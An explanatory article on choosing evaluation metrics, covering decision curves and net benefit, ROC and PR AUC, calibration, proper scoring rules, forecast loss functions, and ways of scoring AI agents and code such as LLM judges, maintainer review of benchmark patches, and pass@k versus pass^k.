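People often disagree about the right threshold. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) deals with this by plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating nobody. Vickers and Elkin wanted a method that accounts for consequences but needs no data beyond the test set. The clinic's decision curve would include the values below. Each threshold corresponds to a different cost per call, and phoning nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

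| Threshold | Cost of a call | Model A | Model B | Phone everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 | 0.074 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 10% | $4 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 20% | $8 | 0.006 | 0.019 | −0.125 |

Model A is better until the threshold reaches about 15.6%, which corresponds to a call cost of a little over $6. At a 5% threshold, model B is no better than phoning everyone, because even its lowest-risk patients have a 7% chance of missing their appointments.

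A model with high recall may have only a slightly higher net benefit than treating everyone. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tests ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women who had surgery. Clinicians from several countries thought that thresholds between 5% and 40% were reasonable for choosing advanced surgery over conservative surgery. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have a net benefit of about 0.43. The difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 women unnecessary advanced surgery without missing any more cancers. Recall does not show this benefit, because ADNEX's recall is 95% and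 giving everyone advanced surgery has a recall of 100%.

The standard formula for net benefit assumes that staff can act on every case above the threshold. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, propose calculating the "realized net benefit" under limits such as three available intensive care beds. With a limit of 500 calls, model A's net benefit falls from 0.050 to 0.011, while model B's stays at 0.022. Flores and colleagues show that when the number of cases staff can act on is fixed, net benefit ranks models in the same order as precision at k, so the clinic can then use precision at k, which is simpler.

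Net benefit also leaves out the cost of running the model. This cost is small if the clinic already has the data, but not if the model needs an invasive test. An analyst can subtract it using Vickers and Elkin's method.

The threshold rule also relies on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Net benefit falls if poor calibration puts patients on the wrong side of the threshold. Expected cost can hide poor calibration because analysts often choose the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test data. For ADNEX, this was 6% instead of the 10% that the costs implied, because the model's probabilities were too low. A hospital that used the model at 10% would not get the expected cost calculated at 6%.

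### F-beta and the area under the precision-recall curve

F-beta combines precision and recall in one number:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The most common version of the F-measure is F1, which weights precision and recall equally. Setting β above 1 gives recall more weight. The score is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model cannot do well by flagging everything or almost nothing. The F-measure ignores true negatives. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) explains that this is reasonable in document search, where there are vast numbers of irrelevant documents and nobody cares how many the system correctly left out. In other settings, the negatives usually matter.

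The F1 score therefore depends on which class the engineers label as positive. With 500 flags, model B's predictions have an F1 of 0.33 when absence is the positive class and 0.95 when attendance is.

F1 can also lead to the wrong choice of model. Model B's best F1 is 0.33, at 500 calls, and model A's is 0.32, at 5,000 calls. Without a limit on calls, choosing model B for its higher F1 would cost the clinic $10,000 a month.

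A natural remedy is to choose β to reflect the costs. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) derives the exact relationship:

1 − Fβ = expected cost / (β² × share of positives + share flagged)

Here the expected cost counts a false positive as 1 and a false negative as β². A missed absentee costs the clinic nine times as much as a wasted call, so β should be 3. But the share flagged is in the denominator, so flagging more cases improves the score even if the expected cost stays the same. Phoning model B's top 500 gains $8,000 but has an F3 of only 0.26, compared with 0.53 for phoning everyone, which gains nothing. A team that knows the costs well enough to choose β can avoid this distortion by calculating the expected cost directly.

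The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it, PR AUC or AUPRC, summarises the ranking in one number. Engineers usually estimate it by average precision, which multiplies the precision at each threshold by the recall gained since the previous one:

average precision = Σ (recallᵢ − recallᵢ₋₁) × precisionᵢ

Average precision is about 0.20 for model A (0.15 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.19 + 0.05 × 0.10) and about 0.21 for model B (0.25 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.13 + 0.35 × 0.10), though model A has the higher ROC AUC. The difference of 0.01 gives little idea of how much better model B is with 500 calls. Without a limit on calls, model A is the better choice despite its lower average precision.

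The baseline for PR AUC depends on the miss rate. A random ranking scores about 0.10 in the clinic, where 10% of patients miss their appointments, and would score about 0.50 if half of them did. PR AUCs from populations with different miss rates are therefore not comparable.

### The dispute over default metrics

Researchers often publish models before anyone has decided how to use them, but they still need a metric to compare the models. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the papers on yes-or-no predictions used it. ROC AUC was the most common at CHIL, a health research conference. Accuracy is equivalent to net benefit at a threshold of 50%, so it is suitable only when both kinds of error are equally harmful.

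Many researchers recommend PR AUC over ROC AUC when positive cases are rare. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*. The false positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of negatives, so if there are very many negatives, a large number of false alarms still produces a low rate and the ROC curve looks good. In the clinic, 250 wasted calls are half of model B's list but give a false positive rate of only 2.8%.

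McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason for choosing between the two. They place a threshold at the score of each positive case and average over those thresholds:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − share of negatives × average of (false positive rate / share of cases flagged)

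Dividing by the share flagged gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, where few cases are flagged. Suppose an attender is first on the clinic's list and an absentee is second. Swapping them raises the precision at that absentee's position from 1/2 to 1. Now suppose the 200th absentee is in position 1,000, just below an attender. Swapping those two raises the precision only from 200/1,000 to 200/999. Average precision is the mean of these values over all absentees, so the first swap raises it much more. Each swap raises ROC AUC by the same amount, one pair in 9,000,000.

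This weighting can harm a group with fewer positive cases. In a simulation, McDermott and colleagues created two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, and repeatedly made whichever small change to the ranking most improved one of the metrics. Optimising ROC AUC improved the ranking in both groups. Optimising PR AUC improved it mainly in the group with more positives, and in the more realistic version of the simulation made it worse in the other group. Results on four public datasets were mixed when the groups had similar rates, but the effect grew as the difference in rates increased.

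They also searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 that said PR AUC was better when positives are rare. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim.

Their proof shows what each metric rewards, but a team still has to decide which errors matter for its decision. They recommend PR AUC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly tests. They recommend ROC AUC for sharing scarce resources fairly between groups, even though errors near the top of the ranking matter most there. In the clinic, this would mean choosing model A for the 500 calls, although it prevents fewer misses. Comparing recall at 500 for each group of patients would address fairness more directly.

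Flores and colleagues object to ROC AUC for a different reason, which they take from the statistician David Hand. For a calibrated model, the AUC amounts to an average cost of errors over many thresholds, each weighted by how often the model gives that score. Model A gives half of the patients a score of 1%, and model B gives the same half a score of 7%. Model A's AUC therefore puts half its weight on the case where a call costs $0.40, and model B's puts half on the case where it costs $2.80, regardless of what the clinic pays.

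They propose averaging the loss from errors over only the thresholds that people consider plausible. Their example is tamoxifen, a breast cancer prevention drug that different guidelines recommend above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared four models, including one they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had an AUC of 0.591, below the best model's 0.606, and the highest loss when they averaged over all thresholds. Between 1.66% and 3%, however, it had the lowest loss. This is a single dataset, but it shows the same reversal as the clinic's two models.

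Van Calster and colleagues defend ROC AUC only as a measure of how well a model separates people with and without the condition. They see no reason to call it misleading when positives are rare, but add that no AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful. They assess 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that no model can score better on average than one that gives the correct probabilities, and it should either be purely statistical or correctly account for the consequences of errors. F1 is the only measure that fails both criteria.

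ADNEX shows why the first criterion matters. There were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, so the researchers corrected its probabilities. The correction made the probabilities more accurate, and the model's net benefit did not fall. But its F1 and classification accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse, because the higher probabilities put more women with benign tumours above the threshold. A team that judged the correction by either metric would have rejected it.

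The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends that medical studies always report four things:

- ROC AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition.

Vickers co-wrote both this guidance and the original work on decision curves, so its recommendation of net benefit is not independent. Readers can check the ADNEX results, though, because the researchers have released the predictions and code.

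ROC AUC is easiest to justify when many organisations will use a model in different ways. If a research team doesn't know whether a hospital can phone 50 patients or 5,000, it has no reason to value one correction to the ranking over another. A higher AUC often means a more useful model. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* simulates how a hospital with limited staff might prevent readmissions. In that simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.85 produced much larger expected savings than one with 0.73. But the AUCs of the clinic's two models differ by about as much, and the model with the lower AUC is better for 500 calls. Even when the difference in AUC is large, it is still necessary to check whether the curves cross.

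Not knowing the threshold is also only a temporary reason to use AUC. Vickers and colleagues point out that nobody can use a model to make decisions without a threshold, since a predicted risk of 40% doesn't help until someone decides whether that is high. AUC is reasonable for comparing models during research, but an organisation deciding whether to adopt a model should use a metric that reflects its own costs and capacity. Many studies don't report such a metric. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models for cardiac surgery, found that decision curves were still the exception in that field.

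### Matching the metric to the decision

Google advises teams to agree on a single metric to optimise and to set minimum values for others. A team detecting fraud, for example, might maximise recall while keeping precision above a certain level. This prevents arguments when different metrics favour different models, but a minimum can be expensive if the team doesn't base it on costs. Van Calster and colleagues warn against requirements such as finding at least 90% of cancers, because the threshold needed to meet them varies with the model and the population. If the clinic required a recall of 90%, staff using model B would have to phone about 8,570 patients, and the monthly gain would fall from $8,000 to about $1,700.

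The table matches common types of decision to metrics.

| Decision | Metric | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Act on a fixed number of cases | Precision or recall at k | The best model may change if capacity does |
| Act on every case worth the cost, with known costs | Expected cost, or net benefit at the threshold the costs imply | The assumed effect of acting may be wrong |
| Act on every case worth the cost, with disputed costs | Decision curve over the plausible thresholds | The curves may cross within that range |
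| Act on cases worth the cost, up to a limit | Realised net benefit | The limit may differ from day to day |
| Make decisions where both errors cost the same | Accuracy | The costs are rarely equal |
| Retrieve documents when irrelevant ones don't matter and costs are unknown | F-beta | Flagging more cases can raise the score without reducing costs |
| Pick a few top candidates, number not yet known, when false positives are expensive | PR AUC | It can favour groups with more positive cases |
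| Compare models before anyone has chosen a use | ROC AUC, with the curves plotted | The model with the higher AUC may be worse for the eventual use |

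## Metrics for probabilities and quantities

When staff phone the 500 patients at the top of a list, only the order of the list matters. The probabilities themselves matter when different people apply different thresholds to them. Suppose the clinic shares its model with two other clinics. The original clinic, where a call costs $4, should phone patients whose risk of missing an appointment is above 10%. The threshold should be 5% at the clinic where a call costs $2, and 20% at the one where it costs $8. All three can use the same predictions, but only if about 12% of the patients given a 12% risk miss their appointments, and likewise for other predicted risks.

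People also base personal decisions on probabilities. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of a model that estimates a couple's chance of having a baby through in vitro fertilisation. If its estimates are much too high, it gives couples false hope, no matter how well it ranks them by their chances.

### Calibration

If a model is calibrated, about 12% of the patients given a 12% risk will miss their appointments, and the same holds for every other prediction. Engineers check this with a calibration plot, which compares the average prediction in each group of patients with the group's actual miss rate. Comparing only the overall averages is a weaker check, because predictions that are too high for some patients can cancel out predictions that are too low for others. Researchers have suggested that a precise plot needs at least 200 people with the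 event and 200 without it, which the clinic easily exceeds in a month.

Suppose the model gives a patient a 12% risk, but the true risk is 6%. At the clinic's usual costs, staff expect a $4 call to save 0.4 × 12% × $100, or $4.80, so they phone the patient. The call saves only $2.40 on average, for an expected loss of $1.60. If the model instead gives 6% to a patient whose true risk is 12%, staff don't call, and the clinic misses an expected gain of only $0.80.

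The AUC cannot detect either mistake. For example, if an engineer doubled all of model B's probabilities, its three groups would have predicted risks of 100%, 17.8% and 14% instead of 50%, 8.9% and 7%. The order of the patients would not change, so the AUC would still be 0.63. But with a 10% threshold and no limit on calls, staff would phone all 10,000 patients instead of 500, and the clinic's monthly gain would fall from $8,000 to nothing.

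The same thing can happen with real models. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that tested two models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million British patients. Their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.771 and 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 would select 110.

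Models often lose calibration when an organisation uses them on a different population, or when the population changes. Overfitting, or learning random noise in the training data, also tends to make predictions too extreme. Engineers can often correct the probabilities using recent local records. Still, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that medical machine learning studies omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

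Calibration alone is not enough. A model that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated for the clinic, but it doesn't help staff decide whom to phone.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss each measure both calibration and how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients. Let p be the predicted probability of a miss, and let y be 1 if the patient misses the appointment and 0 otherwise:

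Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log loss = average of −ln(p) when y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) when y = 0

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. They differ most when a model is confident and wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of predicting 99% for an event that does not happen, which adds 0.98 to the total for the Brier score but 4.6 for log loss. If the prediction is 100%, the Brier penalty is 1, while the log loss is infinite.

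Accuracy can hide this overconfidence. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu and colleagues compared two models that rated cars. A decision tree was slightly more accurate than a random forest (0.917 against 0.904), but its log loss was much worse (3.00 against 0.335) because it was extremely confident when it was wrong.

Both scores are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that every prediction other than the true probability has a worse expected score. If q is the true probability, the expected Brier score is

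q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the second term depends on the prediction, and it is smallest when p = q. The average absolute difference between p and y has an expected value of q + p(1 − 2q), so the best prediction under this measure is zero for any patient whose risk is below 50%. Van Calster and colleagues therefore warn against using it.

A Brier score is also hard to interpret by itself. By the same algebra, even predicting the true probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which depends on how uncertain the outcome is. Predicting the average risk for everyone scores 0.09 in the clinic, but would score 0.25 if half of all patients missed their appointments. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) therefore recommends comparing scores only within the same population.

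The Brier skill score measures the improvement over this baseline. It is 1 − (Brier score / baseline score), so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses it for weather forecasts and splits it into two parts:

Brier skill score = (resolution − reliability) / baseline score

Resolution measures how much the actual rates differ between groups with different predictions. Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error, so a lower value is better. The table shows the scores for the clinic.

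| Predictions | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| Model A | 0.77 | 0.0812 | 0.269 |
| Model B | 0.63 | 0.0815 | 0.296 |
| Model B, probabilities doubled | 0.63 | 0.1000 | infinite |

Doubling Model B's probabilities creates a calibration error of 0.0185, which is larger than the model's resolution of 0.0085. The doubled version therefore has a worse Brier score than a model that gives everyone the same risk, and it has an infinite log loss because it gives 250 patients who came a 100% risk of not coming.

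### Forecasting a quantity

The best forecast of a quantity depends on the cost of being too high or too low. Suppose the clinic orders flu vaccine weekly, and unused doses expire at the end of the week. Each surplus dose costs $10, and each missing dose costs $30 because a patient has to come back. Suppose also that weekly demand is equally likely to be 40, 50, 60, 80 or 120 doses.

The manager can find the best order by considering one dose at a time. Let F be the probability that the clinic won't need the next dose. On average, ordering it wastes $10 × F and saves $30 × (1 − F) in shortage costs, so it is worth ordering as long as F is below 75%. The right forecast is therefore the 75th percentile of demand, here 80 doses, which is the smallest number that covers demand at least 75% of the time.

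An engineer who wants a model to forecast this number needs a loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, that is lowest at the 75th percentile. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out which forecast is best under each common loss function:

- Squared error, (x − y)², where x is the forecast and y the outcome, is lowest on average when x is the mean.
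- Absolute error, |x − y|, is lowest at the median. Raising the forecast by one dose reduces the error whenever demand is higher and increases it whenever demand is lower, so the best forecast has equal chances on either side.
- Pinball loss is lowest at a chosen quantile α, such as 0.75 for the 75th percentile. It is α(y − x) when the forecast is too low and (1 − α)(x − y) when it is too high.

With α = 0.75, a shortage counts three times as much as a surplus of the same size. In general, α should equal the cost of a shortage divided by the sum of the shortage and surplus costs. The table compares four possible orders, including one for 50 doses, which has the lowest average percentage error.

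| Order | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Pinball loss, α = 0.75 | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,200 | 24 | 28% | 17 | $680 |
| 60, the median | 900 | 22 | 29% | 13.5 | $540 |
| 70, the mean | 800 | 24 | 37% | 12 | $480 |
| 80, the 75th percentile | 900 | 26 | 45% | 10.5 | $420 |

The order with the lowest cost has the highest absolute error of the four. Percentage error leads to the most expensive order because it divides each error by actual demand, which penalizes forecasts that are too high in quiet weeks especially heavily. It is still common in business. In the three most recent surveys Gneiting lists, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it.

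A mismatch between the forecast and the loss function can make a skilled forecaster look worse than an ignorant one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew how the price was generated and forecast its true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, although the statistician did much better on squared error. If the statistician had known that forecasts would be scored on absolute error, he could have forecast the median and scored 0.86. Gneiting therefore argues that people who request a forecast should specify in advance either the loss function or the quantity they want, such as the mean.

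### When errors of equal size lead to different actions

Pinball loss suits the vaccine order because the consequences worsen steadily as the error grows. But in Google's video-cache example, the action changes at a cut-off, so forecasts of 28 and 32 for a video that gets 30 views are equally wrong but lead to different actions.

Google recommends predicting the category only when the cut-offs are fixed. Since the cut-offs for caches usually change, it concludes that predicting the number of views is best here, despite the problem with 28 and 32.

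The problem may also be smaller than it looks. If the company set its cut-off where caching breaks even, a video with 30 views is worth about as much as it costs to cache, so the wrong action does little harm. Confusing 10 views with 60 is much more expensive. For a model that predicts the category, both would count as mistakes, but the more expensive one might not count for more. The model could instead predict the probability of each possible number of views. The company could then calculate the expected cost of each action, even after the cut-offs change.

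### General-purpose and tailored scores

A general-purpose score, such as the Brier score, also reflects a judgement about which decisions matter. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains this with a theorem from 1989. Suppose that, at a threshold t, each false positive carries a penalty of t and each false negative a penalty of 1 − t. Essentially every proper score for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted sum of these penalties over all thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. Log loss weights them by 1 / (t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 11 at 10% and about 101 at 1%.

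This explains why the clinic's two models have almost the same Brier score but clearly different log losses. Model A identifies 5,000 patients with a risk of only 1%, which is most useful at very low thresholds, where log loss puts much of its weight. The true probabilities have the best expected score under any proper rule, but the ranking of two imperfect models can depend on the rule. Even so, *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) notes that there is very little research on which proper score to choose, and that most people use one of a few standard ones.

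The main argument for general-purpose scores is that a model may have many users, and the engineers don't know how harmful false positives and false negatives are for each of them. A score for one threshold depends only on whether each prediction is above or below that threshold. At a threshold of 10%, predictions of 12% and 90% for a patient count the same, but they would lead a clinic with a threshold of 20% to different decisions.

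*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) argues against using the Brier score for a specific decision. Its example is a condition that affects 20% of patients and is fatal unless doctors find it early, when a fairly harmless treatment cures it. One test finds 95% of cases but gives 50% of healthy patients a false alarm, while another finds 50% of cases and gives 5% of healthy patients a false alarm. Doctors should clearly prefer the first test. But its Brier score is worse (0.139 against 0.117), even when each result is converted into the correct probability of disease. At a 5% threshold, its net benefit is much better (0.169 against 0.098).

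Flores and colleagues accept that the Brier score includes thresholds that no doctor would use, so they average over only the plausible ones. They move any prediction outside the plausible range to the nearest end, calculate the Brier score, and subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment. When they repeated the comparisons by Assel and colleagues, this bounded score ranked the options much as net benefit at a 5% threshold did.

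For the three clinics, whose thresholds run from 5% to 20%, model A's bounded score is about 18% lower than model B's, but its ordinary Brier score is only 0.3% lower. The bounded score is a good compromise when people can agree on a range of thresholds but not on a single one. It still assumes that staff can phone everyone above the threshold, so it would wrongly favour model A if the clinic could make only 500 calls.

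### Learning a score from past decisions

Sometimes nobody can write down how forecast errors affect the final result. For such cases, Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, propose learning a suitable score from data. They start with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities. For every level of demand, a forecast gives a probability that demand will be no higher than that level. The CRPS adds up the squared errors of these probabilities across all levels.

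Their method gives more weight to the levels of demand that matter most for the decision. For each past forecast, they calculate the profit from the decision it would have led to. They then train a small neural network to stretch or compress the scale of demand so that the CRPS on the new scale, after a linear adjustment, matches the profit as closely as possible. They prove that the score remains proper if the new scale keeps all levels in the same order and the linear adjustment doesn't reverse the score.

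In a test with artificial data, the network almost perfectly recovered the weights the researchers had used. They then simulated a seafood distributor that decides each month how much tuna to buy, using real data on demand and prices. For each of two subsets of the data, they trained the network on 120 months and tested it on 24 others. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when unrelated and −1 when opposite. The table shows the average test results.

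| Score | Kendall's tau | Average error in estimating the financial result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRPS | 0.15 | €2.18 million |
| Learned score | 0.73 | €0.64 million |

The improvement in ranking is large, but the rankings compare individual months under one forecasting method, so the test did not show that the learned score would pick the more profitable of two models. Part of the fall in error is unsurprising, because the learned score was fitted to amounts in euros and the ordinary CRPS is not in euros. The appendix gives a purchase cost 2.5 times the selling price. The distributor should buy nothing at that cost, so the two figures are presumably swapped.

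Shahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs enough representative examples of past decisions and may fail on new data without them. It is most useful when calculating the result of each decision is slow or expensive. The tuna distributor can calculate its profit with one formula, so it could compare models by the profit each would have produced. A supplier that doesn't know who will use its forecasts can't use either approach, so it has good reason to report a general-purpose score with a calibration plot.

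## Metrics for generated text, code and AI agents

A forecast can be scored against one recorded outcome, such as the number of doses patients needed, but generated text and code rarely have a single right answer. Two summaries of the same medical record can both be good without sharing a sentence, and programmers can fix the same bug in many ways.

Suppose the clinic gives its 500 monthly calls to an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. The agent phones each patient, confirms the appointment or agrees a new time, and updates the booking system. Before it speaks to real patients, the engineers test it on simulated calls, which they could score in five ways.

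| Method | In the clinic | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Compare the final booking with the correct one | Tasks with one right result | The reference may be wrong, and other good answers lose marks |
| Automated test | Run a program that checks that the new slot was free | Work whose requirements a program can check, such as code | It misses whatever nobody wrote a check for |
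| Rubric | Tick off a list, such as whether the agent gave the right time | Work with several separate requirements | A call can tick every box and still go badly |
| Human review | A receptionist listens and decides whether the call was acceptable | Work that people must accept or use | It is slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree |
| Language-model judge | Another language model reads the transcript and scores it | Large amounts of text | It may reward good writing over good decisions |

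Teams often combine these methods, for example by giving a judge a rubric to apply. All five methods assess the calls, so the clinic still has to count missed appointments to find out whether good calls lead more patients to attend.

### Faulty answer keys and language-model judges

Reference answers let everyone who uses them compute the same score, but the people who write them make mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam is a well-known benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, made up of very difficult academic questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from this benchmark, which found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would have scored about 84%, less than a model that had memorised all the reference answers, including the faulty ones.

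Language-model judges seem to work well when they only have to compare a response with a known answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used one to grade answers to simple questions. A model from another company examined the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly correct. It did not examine the answers marked right, so the check could not show how often the judge accepted wrong answers.

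Output is harder to judge when there is no known answer. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) compared systems that advise universities on which students to help, using the records of 800 Open University students. The standard was a rule that used each student's final result to decide what help the student should have had. On day 56 of the course, the rule called for action in about 30% of cases, but the language model GPT-4o recommended it in 73%. At a university with 10,000 students, that would mean about 4,300 unnecessary contacts. A language-model judge still favoured systems of this kind because it scored the quality of the writing, so a fluent explanation of why a student needed a tutor scored higher than a correct but terse recommendation to do nothing.

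This is a small study of one dataset by a single author, who works for a company and designed one of the competing systems. He also wrote the rule, and the systems that followed it best had been trained on it. The study shows what can go wrong with a judge but gives little idea of how often it does. The clinic could check its own judge by asking receptionists to score a random sample of the same calls.

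### Passing tests and being accepted

Automated tests are the usual way to score code. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how well these tests predict whether people would accept the work. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a now-retired benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An agent succeeds on a problem if its change to the code, called a patch, passes the tests. In real projects, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, must also approve the patch.

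METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether good patches were failing the tests. This happened for only one of 27 problems, so the main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed.

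The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had originally accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Because even good patches often failed this review, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, became 50%.

On average, the share of patches that passed the tests was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted rate. These gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests, while maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but others because they broke other parts of the code or did not fix the problem.

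The 68% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. Even if the true figure were 55%, near the bottom of the plausible range, the gap would still be about 16 points.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the gap shrank.

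METR points out several other limits:

- The study covers part of one benchmark and one way of running the agents.
- The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches.
- The agents had one attempt, while programmers usually revise their work after feedback.
- The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models might do better.

METR therefore does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code, and suspects that better prompts would solve many of the problems. It also told the maintainers not to reject patches for lacking their own tests, which favoured the models.

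METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study, had similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that a project could use without further work. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of fixing on average, while the tasks had taken people 1.3 hours. Such patches might still save time, which neither the test score nor the acceptance rate measures.

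Newer models can also fall short of what an employer wants. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Benchmarks outside software can also measure less than their names suggest. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or safety. Many benchmarks gave that quality a vague or disputed definition, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Before relying on a benchmark, a team should read some of its tasks and find out how it scores them.

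If a company wants its engineers to finish work sooner, accepted patches and the time spent fixing them are closer to its goal than test scores are. Tests are still an easy way to compare versions of an agent during development.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A language model can give a different answer each time it attempts the same task, so its score depends on how many attempts count. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

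pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success in k tries

pass^k = p^k, the chance of success in all k tries

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@k is nearly 100% and pass^k is only 43%.

Pass@k suits work where a reliable check can pick out a good attempt. For example, a mathematician who can check proofs by computer may run a model eight times and need only one proof to work. Pass^k suits work that takes effect before anyone checks it, like the clinic's calls. An agent that handles 99% of calls correctly will make about five mistakes in a month of 500 calls, and has less than a 1% chance of making none. To have a 95% chance of making none, it would have to handle about 99.99% of calls correctly.

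These formulas apply to a single task, and using them with a success rate averaged over many tasks can be misleading. An agent with an average success rate of 90% might succeed 90% of the time on every task, or it might always succeed on 90% of the tasks and always fail on the rest. In the second case, pass@8 and pass^8 are both 90%. More attempts would not help, but the clinic could learn which calls the agent cannot handle and give those to staff.

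Engineers should therefore run each task several times. If a model succeeds in c of n runs, they can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With five successes in six runs, the success rate on a single try is 83%, but pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six runs include a success.

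Kelly and colleagues used these metrics to measure how reliable models are on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Their benchmark has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. They ran each of 18 models six times on every question. Their strictest metric, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly in four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The table shows five of the models.

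| Model | One try | Pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. All five scored 100% when one correct answer in 16 was enough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points below it on family pass^4. About 4 points of its shortfall came from refusals, which the benchmark counts as failures.

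GPT-6.2 Astra mostly fails the same questions repeatedly. If each of its answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, its pass^4 would be about 91.5%, well below the actual 97.5%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right in only some runs.

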